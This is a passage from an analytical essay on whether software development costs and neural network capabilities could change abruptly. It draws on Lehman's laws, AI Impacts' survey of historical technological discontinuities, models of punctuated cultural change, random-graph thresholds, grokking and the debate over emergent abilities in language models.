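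Lehman's laws were based on little evidence. According to *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (Torres, Baltes and colleagues, 2025), he relied on at most eight programs, and sometimes only three, and gave no explicit details about them. The law of increasing complexity is also hard to refute, because if a program gets simpler, one can always say that somebody did the work needed to simplify it.

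Neamtiu and colleagues tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, with 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. Each of the other six, including the law of increasing complexity, either failed for some programs or had results that depended on the measure used.

A study of 108 small open-source projects, which Mens also reviews, gives less support to the law of increasing complexity. It calculated complexity by multiplying the number of links between modules by a measure of how poorly each module held together. Complexity stayed flat in 53 projects, rose in 38 and fell in 17. Eleven of those 17 grew over the same period, so software can grow without becoming more complex. However, many of the flat projects had stopped growing, and in small projects a few people can still keep the code tidy.

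Torres and colleagues studied 95 Java projects and reported more support for increasing complexity. They measured entropy, a quantity from information theory that is higher when a text uses many different symbols about equally often. Total entropy rose in 94 projects, which they count as support, but this is a generous reading because a growing program naturally contains more information. Entropy per file is a better indicator, and it kept rising in only 21 projects and eventually stabilised in 73. Entropy was also only weakly related to the usual measure of complexity, the number of separate paths through the code.

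Lehman's claim that an organisation's work rate stays constant has held up less well. In the 95 projects, activity came in bursts. Entropy could stay flat for 200 changes, or double within 50 and then fall by up to half. Neamtiu and colleagues also describe a study of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which grew at an accelerating rate from about 200,000 lines in 1994 to more than 2 million in 2000. Both results come from open-source projects, which can attract more volunteers as they become popular, so a company with a fixed staff might still behave as Lehman described. But Linux's growth is hard to reconcile with any theory in which size alone soon stops a program from growing.

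The same pressures may operate between programs, since most software now relies on packages that other people maintain. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) hypothesizes that laws similar to Lehman's govern these networks of packages.

### Links and the cost of change

The copying model explains a lot with three parameters, but so do competing models. Mens describes one model in which programmers only reorganise existing code, and another that adds links at random under a rule known as the Yule process. Both produce networks much like the real ones. Researchers often cannot even tell whether the incoming links follow a power law or a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail. Copying is certainly common in programming, so it is a plausible cause, but the model's good fit does not show that copying produced the real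 networks.

Copying may also be less harmful than the equation implies. Valverde and colleagues list its drawbacks, including bugs that spread with the copied code and higher maintenance costs. But programmers copy code they already trust, and Solé and Valverde cite evidence that duplicated code is more stable than the rest.

The bigger weakness is that none of these studies of network growth measured how many hours a change took, so they don't show that more links mean more work. Where researchers have compared link counts with practical problems, the results depend on the direction of the links. In one study that Mens reviews, parts that relied on many others were more prone to faults and changes, but parts that many others relied on were not. Counting lines of code and branches predicted problems better than a measure that combined links in both directions.

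So the heavily used parts, which look alarming on a map, may be among the safer ones. They tend to be small, and programmers change them less often. Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers changed interfaces, the agreed ways for other parts to call a piece of code, about ten times less often than the code behind them. In the hotel program, someone can make *date* faster without touching *booking*, as long as other parts can still use dates in the same way. Maps of links also miss some dependencies. For example, programmers may always have to change two files together although neither names the other.

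Structure still matters. Mens cites work linking more complex structure to more bugs, more maintenance effort and greater difficulty bringing in new developers. In an experiment with professional programmers, the links between modules and the coherence within them jointly affected how much effort a change took. But for Windows Vista and the programming tool Eclipse, researchers predicted defects better when they combined the map of dependencies with a record of who had worked on which part. Some of the difficulty of changing a large program therefore comes from how its developers divide the work, which a count of links between files doesn't measure.

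## How often have technologies jumped after a long stasis?

Tangled dependencies help explain why large programs stay expensive to change. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that other technologies also stagnated for a long time and then suddenly improved. The number of such cases depends on how far an advance must exceed the earlier trend to count as a jump.

### Measuring a jump

The exact rule for counting a discontinuity in years comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, part of a long study by a research group that wanted to know whether AI might advance abruptly. It subtracts the time that the advance itself took:

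(advance ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years actually taken

If a quantity usually rises by 2 units a year and then rises by 42 in one year, it has made 21 years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is 20 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses growth factors. If a quantity usually doubles every ten years and then rises eightfold in a year, it has made 30 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 29 years.

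If a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the missing progress all at once, the jump does not count as a discontinuity, because the measure subtracts the years of waiting. But where progress has always been slow, even a modest advance equals many years of progress at the past rate. On a trend of 0.1 units a year, the same 42 units would be a discontinuity of 419 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with the trend. Many trend lines can fit sparse or noisy data, so a point far above one of them may not be surprising.

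By this measure, a jump that ended the stagnation of complex software might look small. If productivity had grown threefold every ten years, as in Jones's estimate for structured methods in COBOL, a tenfold gain in a single year would be a discontinuity of about 20 years. A discontinuity of 100 years would require a gain of about 66,000-fold. If productivity had not grown at all, any gain would be infinitely far ahead of the trend, so the doubts about software's past growth also apply to any claim about a jump.

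### The survey

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps. It got them by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. Its researchers then looked for historical data on related quantities, and set many suggestions aside because they found none. The results, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, cover 38 trends in about 21 areas. These trends contain 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them one by one:

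| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 |
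| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

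The *Great Eastern* is the shakiest entry. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but the estimate that it was 400 years ahead of the trend assumes that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. The warships that Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general grew more like a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster towards a date at which it becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

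Whether a technology appears to have jumped also depends on which quantity is measured. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. For a 140-character message, this was a jump equal to two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, and Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes got faster and flew farther every few years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points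 out that someone watching the speed of rockets could have forecast the missile's 1957 jump in the same way.

A neural network could cause a jump like this in software even if it steadily got better at changing code. Its value for a bank's main system would stay close to zero until it was reliable enough for the bank to let it change that system's code, and then rise fast.

### Explosives, superconductors and penicillin

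Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, this was about 7,000 years of progress at once, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

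The cost of an explosion, however, did not clearly fall. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives a possible reason for the lack of a clear drop: people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. Software buyers care a great deal about cost, so this argument suggests that progress on it would be gradual.

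Nuclear weapons also come up in debates about AI because of critical mass. A small pile of fissile material is almost inert, but adding enough material lets it sustain a chain reaction. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) separates this threshold from the jump in explosive power. The jump seems to have come mainly from the energy source, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. The threshold still mattered, because a bomb needs a chain reaction, but how much is disputed. In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant thought it was a mistake to attribute the bomb's suddenness entirely to the physics of a supercritical mass, since producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the progress, but another participant disagreed.

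Superconductors followed a similar course, but the jump came from a new kind of material rather than a new source of energy. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. Mercury, the first one known, had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin, about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The record rose slowly from 1911, and was rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 another that worked at 93. That 58-kelvin increase equaled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate (58 ÷ 0.41). Subtracting the one year it took gives the 140 years in the table. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports a pace of 5.7 kelvin a year in the years that followed.

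Penicillin, by contrast, did not produce a jump in progress against syphilis deaths in the United States, the quantity the researchers could measure best. Deaths fell quickly around the time it arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked almost as well on patients who took it, but penicillin was far less unpleasant to take, which made treatment more likely. Penicillin probably did more to reduce the overall burden of treatment, but that burden had already been falling dramatically, and Grace found no ready figures for it.

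The survey's two AI trends were also smooth by this standard. The best chess program was never ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led many researchers to take up neural networks, the method it used. It was only a few years ahead of trend, though that trend was based on just two years of data.

### Jumps and changes of pace

Stagnation is a slow pace of progress, so one jump doesn't necessarily end it. The Pyramid of Djoser began a run of five record-breaking pyramids that raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The land speed record, by contrast, rose by 1.8 miles an hour per year until about the first jet-propelled car and by 164 miles an hour per year after that, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress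 when it treated the whole series as one linear trend. The printing press also had its clearest effect on pace, with the doubling time of Western European book production falling from 104 years to 43.

Jumps and changes of pace tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in what networks can do with software would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and over a decade the faster pace could easily matter more than the jump.

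### A sample chosen for its jumps

AI Impacts found large robust discontinuities in 32% of the trends it studied, but this is not an estimate for technology in general, because it was looking for jumps and described its sample as heavily skewed towards them. Some evidence suggests the skew matters less than it seems. AI Impacts studied some trends only for short periods, so it may have missed jumps, and Grace reports finding many discontinuities where nobody was particularly looking. It would be surprising if these offset the bias of a search that began by asking people for examples of abrupt change.

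Large jumps also clustered in certain kinds of quantity, according to a breakdown by AI Impacts (2015):

| Kind of quantity | Trends | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as superconducting temperature | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance, or roughly the point of the product | 6 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 1 |

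The labour needed to build and change a large system is closer to a measure of performance than to a feature. Six trends is a very small sample, and the researchers sorted them loosely. Still, if large jumps were equally common in every group of trends, a group of six independent trends would have none only about one time in twenty.

### Transitions in computing

The survey's 21 areas do not include computer design or software development, so it does not measure how large the jumps in computing were. The causes of those jumps are easier to establish.

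*Sustainable software development in science* recounts that in the 1940s people hardly treated software and hardware as separate things, because programming was tied to a computer's physical design. Operators of ENIAC, an American computer with about 18,000 valves, originally had to set switches and plug in cables for each new problem. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, so a new program needs no new wiring. An early one, which ran its first program in Manchester in 1948, had about 550 valves. Software therefore became separate from hardware through a better way of organising a computer, on a machine with about a thirtieth as many valves as ENIAC.

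The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, is a better candidate for a jump that came from size. Manufacturers had been fitting more and more transistors on a chip, and by 1971 they could fit about 2,300, which was enough for Intel's first microprocessor. As with the range of planes, a steady trend had passed a point that mattered. But engineers still had to arrange the transistors into a processor. In a neural network, training does much of the arranging, so the comparison may understate what size can do there. The first microprocessors were also much less powerful than the large computers of the day, but had the advantage of being small and cheap.

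New programming languages have also appeared in bursts. In 2015, Valverde and Solé reconstructed a family tree of programming languages in which the links represent influence, such as that of C on later languages. Some branches have far more descendants than others, and innovations in C and Java were each followed by a burst of new languages. After 1972, languages also mixed features more often across the two main families, imperative and functional. Imperative languages descend from Fortran and give the computer a series of commands. Functional languages descend from Lisp and build programs out of mathematical functions.

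Valverde and colleagues consider two explanations. Cheap microprocessors may have set off the burst from outside by bringing in more programmers and new uses. Or the languages may have caused changes in one another, for instance when a new language built on top of a popular one creates pressure to change the popular one. The dates do little to decide between these explanations, because C appeared in 1972, a year after the first microprocessor. The size of the languages is unlikely to explain the burst, since C was much smaller than PL/I, which IBM had designed to serve every purpose.

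These are bursts in the number and variety of languages, which can grow without programmers getting any more done. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* nevertheless counts programming languages, along with looms and seagoing ships, as evidence that technology typically changes in bursts, while basic vocabulary changes gradually. The ships are weak evidence, because the record of warships shows no discontinuities when compared with the hyperbolic trend that shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s lead.

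### Bursts without an outside shock

The imitation barrier, which Valverde and colleagues apply to software, comes from Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*. In their model, N people repeatedly choose among competing practices. The chance that someone picks a given practice is proportional to

p^J × e^(βU)

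p is the share of people already using the practice, U is how good it is, and, as before, J is the strength of imitation and β is the visibility of merit. When J is 1, people copy a practice in proportion to its popularity. When J is higher, they copy popular practices disproportionately often.

Suppose that N − 1 people use an old practice and one person uses a new one that is better by Δ. The chance of picking the new practice, divided by the chance of picking the old one, is

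e^(βΔ) ÷ (N − 1)^J

For the new practice to survive, at least one of the N people should pick it in the next round, on average. That requires the ratio to be at least 1/(N − 1), so e^(βΔ) has to be at least (N − 1)^(J − 1). Taking logarithms gives the barrier:

Δ ≥ ((J − 1)/β) log(N − 1)

For large N this is practically the same as using log N. When J is 1, the barrier is zero and change is gradual.

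With J at 1.2 and β at 0.5, the barrier is 2.8 in a community of a thousand and 5.5 in a community of a million. If the sizes of new ideas follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about one idea in 350 clears the lower barrier, but only one in 60 million clears the higher. If a tenth of the people try something new in each round, the small community gets a good enough idea every three or four rounds. The large one waits about 600 rounds, despite having a thousand times as many inventors.

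Vidiella and colleagues calculate that progress should stop once (J − 1)/β exceeds about 1.4, but in one of their simulations the ratio is 7.5 and progress continues in bursts. It continues because the simulated people misjudge merit at random, which helps some ideas over the barrier. So the formula is a better guide to what makes bursts likely than to when they stop. The tests used only simulated people, so they don't show what values J and β take among programmers.

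Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, explain the bursts in prehistoric stone tools without relying on imitation. In their model, people occasionally make a "lucky leap", an invention that makes a set of related tools worth having, and they also lose tools over time. Gains and losses eventually balance, and the number of tools levels off at a plateau. Very rarely, a leap changes the conditions for invention. A farming method might feed more people, or writing might stop knowledge from being lost. In the simplest version of the model, the plateau rises with the square of the population, so a method that lets the population grow by 20 to 60% raises the plateau by 44 to 156%. If such leaps are far enough apart for the number of tools to settle in between, the record rises in steps.

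A neural network that made programmers much more inventive would be a game-changing innovation of this kind. But in this model the number of tools rises smoothly with population, with no critical size at which it jumps. Under strong imitation, by contrast, a larger community is harder to change.

Practices may also keep one another from changing. Pascual, Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *Epistasis between cultural traits causes paradigm shifts in cultural evolution*, simulated people with six yes-or-no traits, some of which fit together better than others. As the researchers slowly changed the value of each combination, the population's traits shifted abruptly, but only if the traits depended on one another. Reversing the change did not bring back the old culture. A software company's languages, tools and training depend on one another in a similar way, so a slow improvement in AI could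 leave its habits unchanged for years and then change them all at once.

The broadest data come from *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which covers 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and AI (385 tasks). In every field, records came in clusters separated by long gaps. The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, n, but more slowly than n. Yin and Wang reproduce this with a model in which innovators sometimes start afresh and otherwise improve the current best solution one component at a time. In the model, the number of records grows roughly as n/log n, so it rises about 500-fold between a thousand attempts and a million. Over the same range, it would double with random guessing and rise a thousandfold if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

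Long lulls and sudden bursts are therefore normal, even in fields where nobody suspects a phase transition. Yin and Wang count every record, however small, and measure time in attempts, so their results cannot show how often progress jumps decades ahead.

The models differ on whether a long lull makes a jump more likely. The imitation model gives some support to the idea that pressure for change has been building up during the quiet decades in programming, since the variety of practices increases just before each jump. In the model of Kolodny and colleagues, lucky leaps are equally likely at any moment for a given population, so the length of the wait doesn't affect the chance of a leap. Yin and Wang found that the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next. In their model, after 100 attempts without a record, there is roughly an even chance that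 the next one takes at least 100 more. Only their finding comes from data on real attempts, and it counts against the view that software is overdue for a breakthrough.

### The base rate and neural networks

On average, a trend in the AI Impacts survey had a large robust jump in 0.1% of years, or about 1% per decade. Smaller jumps should also count, since a tenfold gain in software productivity might be a discontinuity of only 20 years. Scaling the rate to include all 20 robust discontinuities gives about 1.4% per decade, and scaling it to all 88 discontinuities, including the doubtful ones, gives about 6%. The selection of trends makes these figures too high. But they also average over long early periods with few records, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher.

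Counting by years could also mislead in a field that moves as fast as AI. Grace's alternative is to count by progress, and about 14% of the progress in a trend came from large robust jumps. If complex software becomes ten times cheaper to build, the chance that most of the gain arrives in one leap might therefore be nearer one in seven than one in a hundred. But the 14% figure comes from the same skewed sample, and no trend in product performance had a large jump.

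The base rate is only loose evidence about neural networks, and even weaker evidence that size would cause a jump. The jumps in the survey came from causes such as a new source of energy, a new class of material, or enough range to cross an ocean. Increases in size itself led to little. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and lost money for years, and its most useful work was laying telegraph cable. Critical mass is the only clear case here in which more of the same material behaved differently, and physicists established it by studying fissile material rather than past inventions. Likewise, experiments on networks of different sizes are a better test of whether they have a threshold than the history of ships and bridges.

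## Can a neural network change abruptly as it grows?

The best-understood network threshold occurs when links are placed at random. *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (Erdős and Rényi, 1960) studies what happens as random links are added between a fixed number of points. The network consists only of small clusters until the points average one link each. Above that average, a single giant cluster forms and all the others stay tiny.

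Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, describes a computer run with a million points. After 400,000 links, the largest cluster contained 168 points. After 600,000 links, it contained 309,433. (Each link has two ends, so these are averages of 0.8 and 1.2 links per point.)

Let c be the average number of links per point and S the share of points in the giant cluster. A point is outside the giant cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average, cS of its links would lead there, and when links fall at random the chance of having none is e^(−cS). The share of points inside is therefore

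S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. When c is 1.2, S is about 0.31, close to the share in the computer run, and when c is 1.5, S is about 0.58.

The giant cluster appears at a sharp point but starts small. At c = 1.01 it contains only about 2% of the points, and it grows smoothly as c increases. Physicists call this a continuous transition. Some other rules produce a sudden jump. Spencer describes a variant that makes networks with many separate clusters more likely, and at its threshold the largest cluster is either tiny or giant.

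The threshold is sharper with more points. The change happens over a range of c proportional to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of points, so the range is roughly 0.01 for a million points and 0.2 for a hundred. But adding points doesn't move a network across the threshold. With 0.8 links per point, even a trillion points would form only fragments. Each neuron in a large artificial network typically has hundreds or thousands of connections, so the network's wiring is far above this threshold before training begins. A comparable threshold in a neural network would have to involve something that training changes, such as which neurons respond together.

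### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, used thresholds of this kind to predict that large AI systems would suddenly change their behaviour. Their paper, *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, was about programs that search through possible solutions and programs that spread signals through a web of linked concepts.

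Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, a student essay, explains the search model. A program looks for a solution by working down a tree of choices, with b branches at each step. A rule of thumb rejects most wrong branches but lets each one through with probability p. Each wrong branch then leads to an average of z = bp more. If z is below 1, wrong paths die out, and the search takes

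(2 − z − p) / (2(1 − z))

steps for each level of the tree. If z is above 1, wrong paths can keep multiplying, and the work grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

With ten branches at each step, the threshold is at p = 10%. A program that lets through 9% of wrong branches needs about 500 steps to search 100 levels deep, while one that lets through 11% needs roughly 700,000. A steadily improving rule of thumb could therefore make a hopeless search easy with little warning. This part of the 1987 work is the most relevant to today's AI, since a neural network can supply the rule of thumb when a program searches for a proof or a code repair. But the threshold depends on the quality of the guesses and the number of branches, so it would differ between problems.

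In *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987) tested the prediction about webs of concepts. In spreading activation programs, an active concept passes activity to its neighbours, which helps the program find related ideas. Each concept also loses some activity at every step. Total activity keeps growing if concepts pass on more than they lose, and settles down if they pass on less. How far the activity reaches depends on the number of links. Shrager and colleagues generated random networks of 100 concepts and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. The share of active concepts rose gradually, as they expected in such a small network. But the results varied most from trial to trial at about 50 links, the predicted threshold of an average of one link per concept.

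The experiment supports the theory for systems of this kind, but they had little in common with a modern neural network. Denser linking carried them across the threshold. The change was not clearly an improvement, because activity that reaches every concept may no longer pick out the relevant ones. Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, cautioned on the basis of models of brain tissue that, although phase transitions must exist in infinite arrays of neurons, finite arrays may have only a marked change in their short-lived behaviour.

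### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers have since found abrupt changes inside neural networks. Most of these changes happen during the training of a network of fixed size, rather than between a smaller network and a larger one.

The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, according to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). A network memorises its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. Then, after much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right. The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

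Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks of many sizes on division in this kind of arithmetic. The smallest could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without any delay, and only the largest memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the examples and finding the rule. Over the range they tested, the number of passes through the data needed for memorising was about

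12 e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's memory capacity that the examples would fill. A network with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 passes, and one with ten times the capacity needs fewer than 40. The time needed to find the rule falls less steeply with size, so in large enough networks memorising usually wins the race.

In these experiments, the larger networks showed a delay but no new ability. Size did affect whether a network could learn the task at all. For arithmetic that wraps around at 113, networks became able to learn it with slightly fewer than the 55,000 or so parameters needed to memorise the examples. This size threshold is real, and researchers can estimate it beforehand, but it applies to a single task with 6,328 training examples.

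More capacity can even prevent generalisation. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a high-capacity model reached about 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of sums but stayed at 0% on a combination of numbers missing from its training, no matter how long it trained.

Language models trained on ordinary text don't grok everything at once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a model memorises different data at different times, and that its performance in each subject improves after a separate delay. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out that some researchers give a model extra training before they test it, so they cannot be sure that the pattern comes from the original training.

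The formation of induction heads is a clearer case. Language models contain attention heads, components that control how much each earlier word influences the prediction of the next one. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared and the latest word is "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". It relies on another head that records which word came before each word. Neither head can continue the pattern without the other, which helps explain why the ability appears abruptly.

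Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero during training and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the network. The timing depended on the starting point. Some small models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

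Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap and inserted them into the copy from just before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the patterns were what the earlier network lacked.

Chance complicates claims about size, because developers can seldom afford to train many large models of the same size. Suppose the probability of learning a skill rises gradually across four network sizes: 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Someone who trained one network of each size would have a 71% chance of seeing a clean step, with every network below a certain size failing and the rest succeeding.

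A network can also get past such an obstacle without growing. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged a network's attention towards the right pattern in an artificial task, it learned smoothly and almost instantly. A network with a different design found the pattern in the same task far more efficiently than the standard kind.

Other studies also point to many separate transitions. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, measured how quickly a model's output changed during training and found abrupt changes at different times for different prompts. Their method also detected that Pythia models respond differently to the numbers 2020 and 2021, probably for the trivial reason that the program that divides text into units treats 2020 as one unit and 2021 as two. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small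 Transformer-Based Language Models*, found an abrupt change in vocabulary early in the training of a model with only 3.6 million parameters, so such changes do not require a large network.

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent to the random graph's threshold. Liu and Wang trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and drew a link between any two neurons whose activity was strongly correlated. Within about 100 training steps, a giant cluster formed in a continuous transition like the one in a random graph. In networks of up to 400 neurons, the cluster later broke up. In larger networks the transition faded, and the neurons remained highly connected at the end of training. In a random graph, by contrast, more points make the threshold sharper. The networks were far smaller than a language model,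 so the trend may not continue, but it doesn't support the idea that larger networks change more abruptly.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares Llama language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In legal reasoning, the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation in the network's internal states fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, while in mathematics it stayed at 501. In programming, the larger model's internal states separated into more distinct groups. Anderson calls these changes phase transitions, but comparing only two sizes cannot show whether a change was sudden. The models also came from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size may not be the only cause.

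### Smooth averages and sudden skills

When researchers compare many sizes of network, the most regular result is a smooth one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way with its size, data and training compute. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues gave it this form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

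L is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that even the best possible model would make, because text is not fully predictable. A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to data. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34, so ten times as many parameters cut the second term by slightly more than half. The formula contains no threshold at which the error would suddenly drop.

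A network's average performance can improve smoothly with size even when it gains individual skills suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 called the quantization model. It treats a network's knowledge as a list of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. The skills that improve the most predictions come first, and larger networks learn more of the list.

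In a simple version, skill number k matters for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of predictions. The first skill matters for half of them, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth. A network with the first n skills then fails on a share

1/(n + 1)

of predictions. With 9 skills it fails on 10%, with 99 skills on 1% and with 999 skills on 0.1%. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the overall failure rate only from 1% to 0.99%. But anyone who tested that skill alone would see the network go from useless to perfect.

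Real networks improve more slowly than this, which in the model means that rare skills make up more of the total. The Pythia results broadly fit the model, since individual abilities appeared abruptly and at scattered times, but they don't show that all of a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces.

If the quantization model is right, it counts against a single great jump. Networks learn the most common skills first, so each new skill improves fewer predictions than the last, and the jumps get smaller as networks grow. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that how often a skill helps predict text is a poor guide to its value. Keeping a design consistent across thousands of files may hardly ever help predict the next word, yet it could be what a coding agent lacks. The cost of software might then fall suddenly without any earlier sign in the average error. The quantization model allows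 for this, but nobody has a list of the skills, so the model can't be used to predict how large a network would have to be for this to happen.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by some of the same researchers, lists arithmetic, college-level exams and identifying a word's intended meaning as examples. On each of these tasks, models did no better than chance until training compute reached a certain level, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from smaller models.

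The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which attributed the apparent jumps in ability to the way tests were scored. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. On three-digit addition, for example, the models seemed to improve suddenly, but the improvement was smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for answers with some digits right.

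*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general point with a hidden score that rises smoothly with a network's scale, s:

z = a log s + b

If a test counts only scores above a pass mark as successes, the result switches from failure to success as soon as z exceeds that mark, even though z has not changed abruptly.

Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a network must get every step right, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for each step:

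| Success at each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A network whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from usually failing a 20-step task to usually completing it. If software work consists of long chains of steps, steady improvement on each step could therefore look like a breakthrough.

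The change is less abrupt than it appears in the table, however. Raising success on the whole task from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step to about a twentieth, whether the task has 20 steps or 100. If that rate fell with network size according to Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, the network would have to become several thousand times as large. With longer tasks, success starts to rise at a larger network size, but going from 10% to 90% still takes nearly the same factor of growth.

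Correcting mistakes could produce a sharper rise. If a program detects every failed step and retries it once, with the same 90% chance of success, the success rate per step becomes 99%. The success rate on the 20-step task then rises from 12% to 82%, even though the network's first attempts are no better.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two replies to Schaeffer and colleagues. One is that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, since a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all. Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute this. They claimed that smooth measures could be used to predict sudden changes in the all-or-nothing scores.

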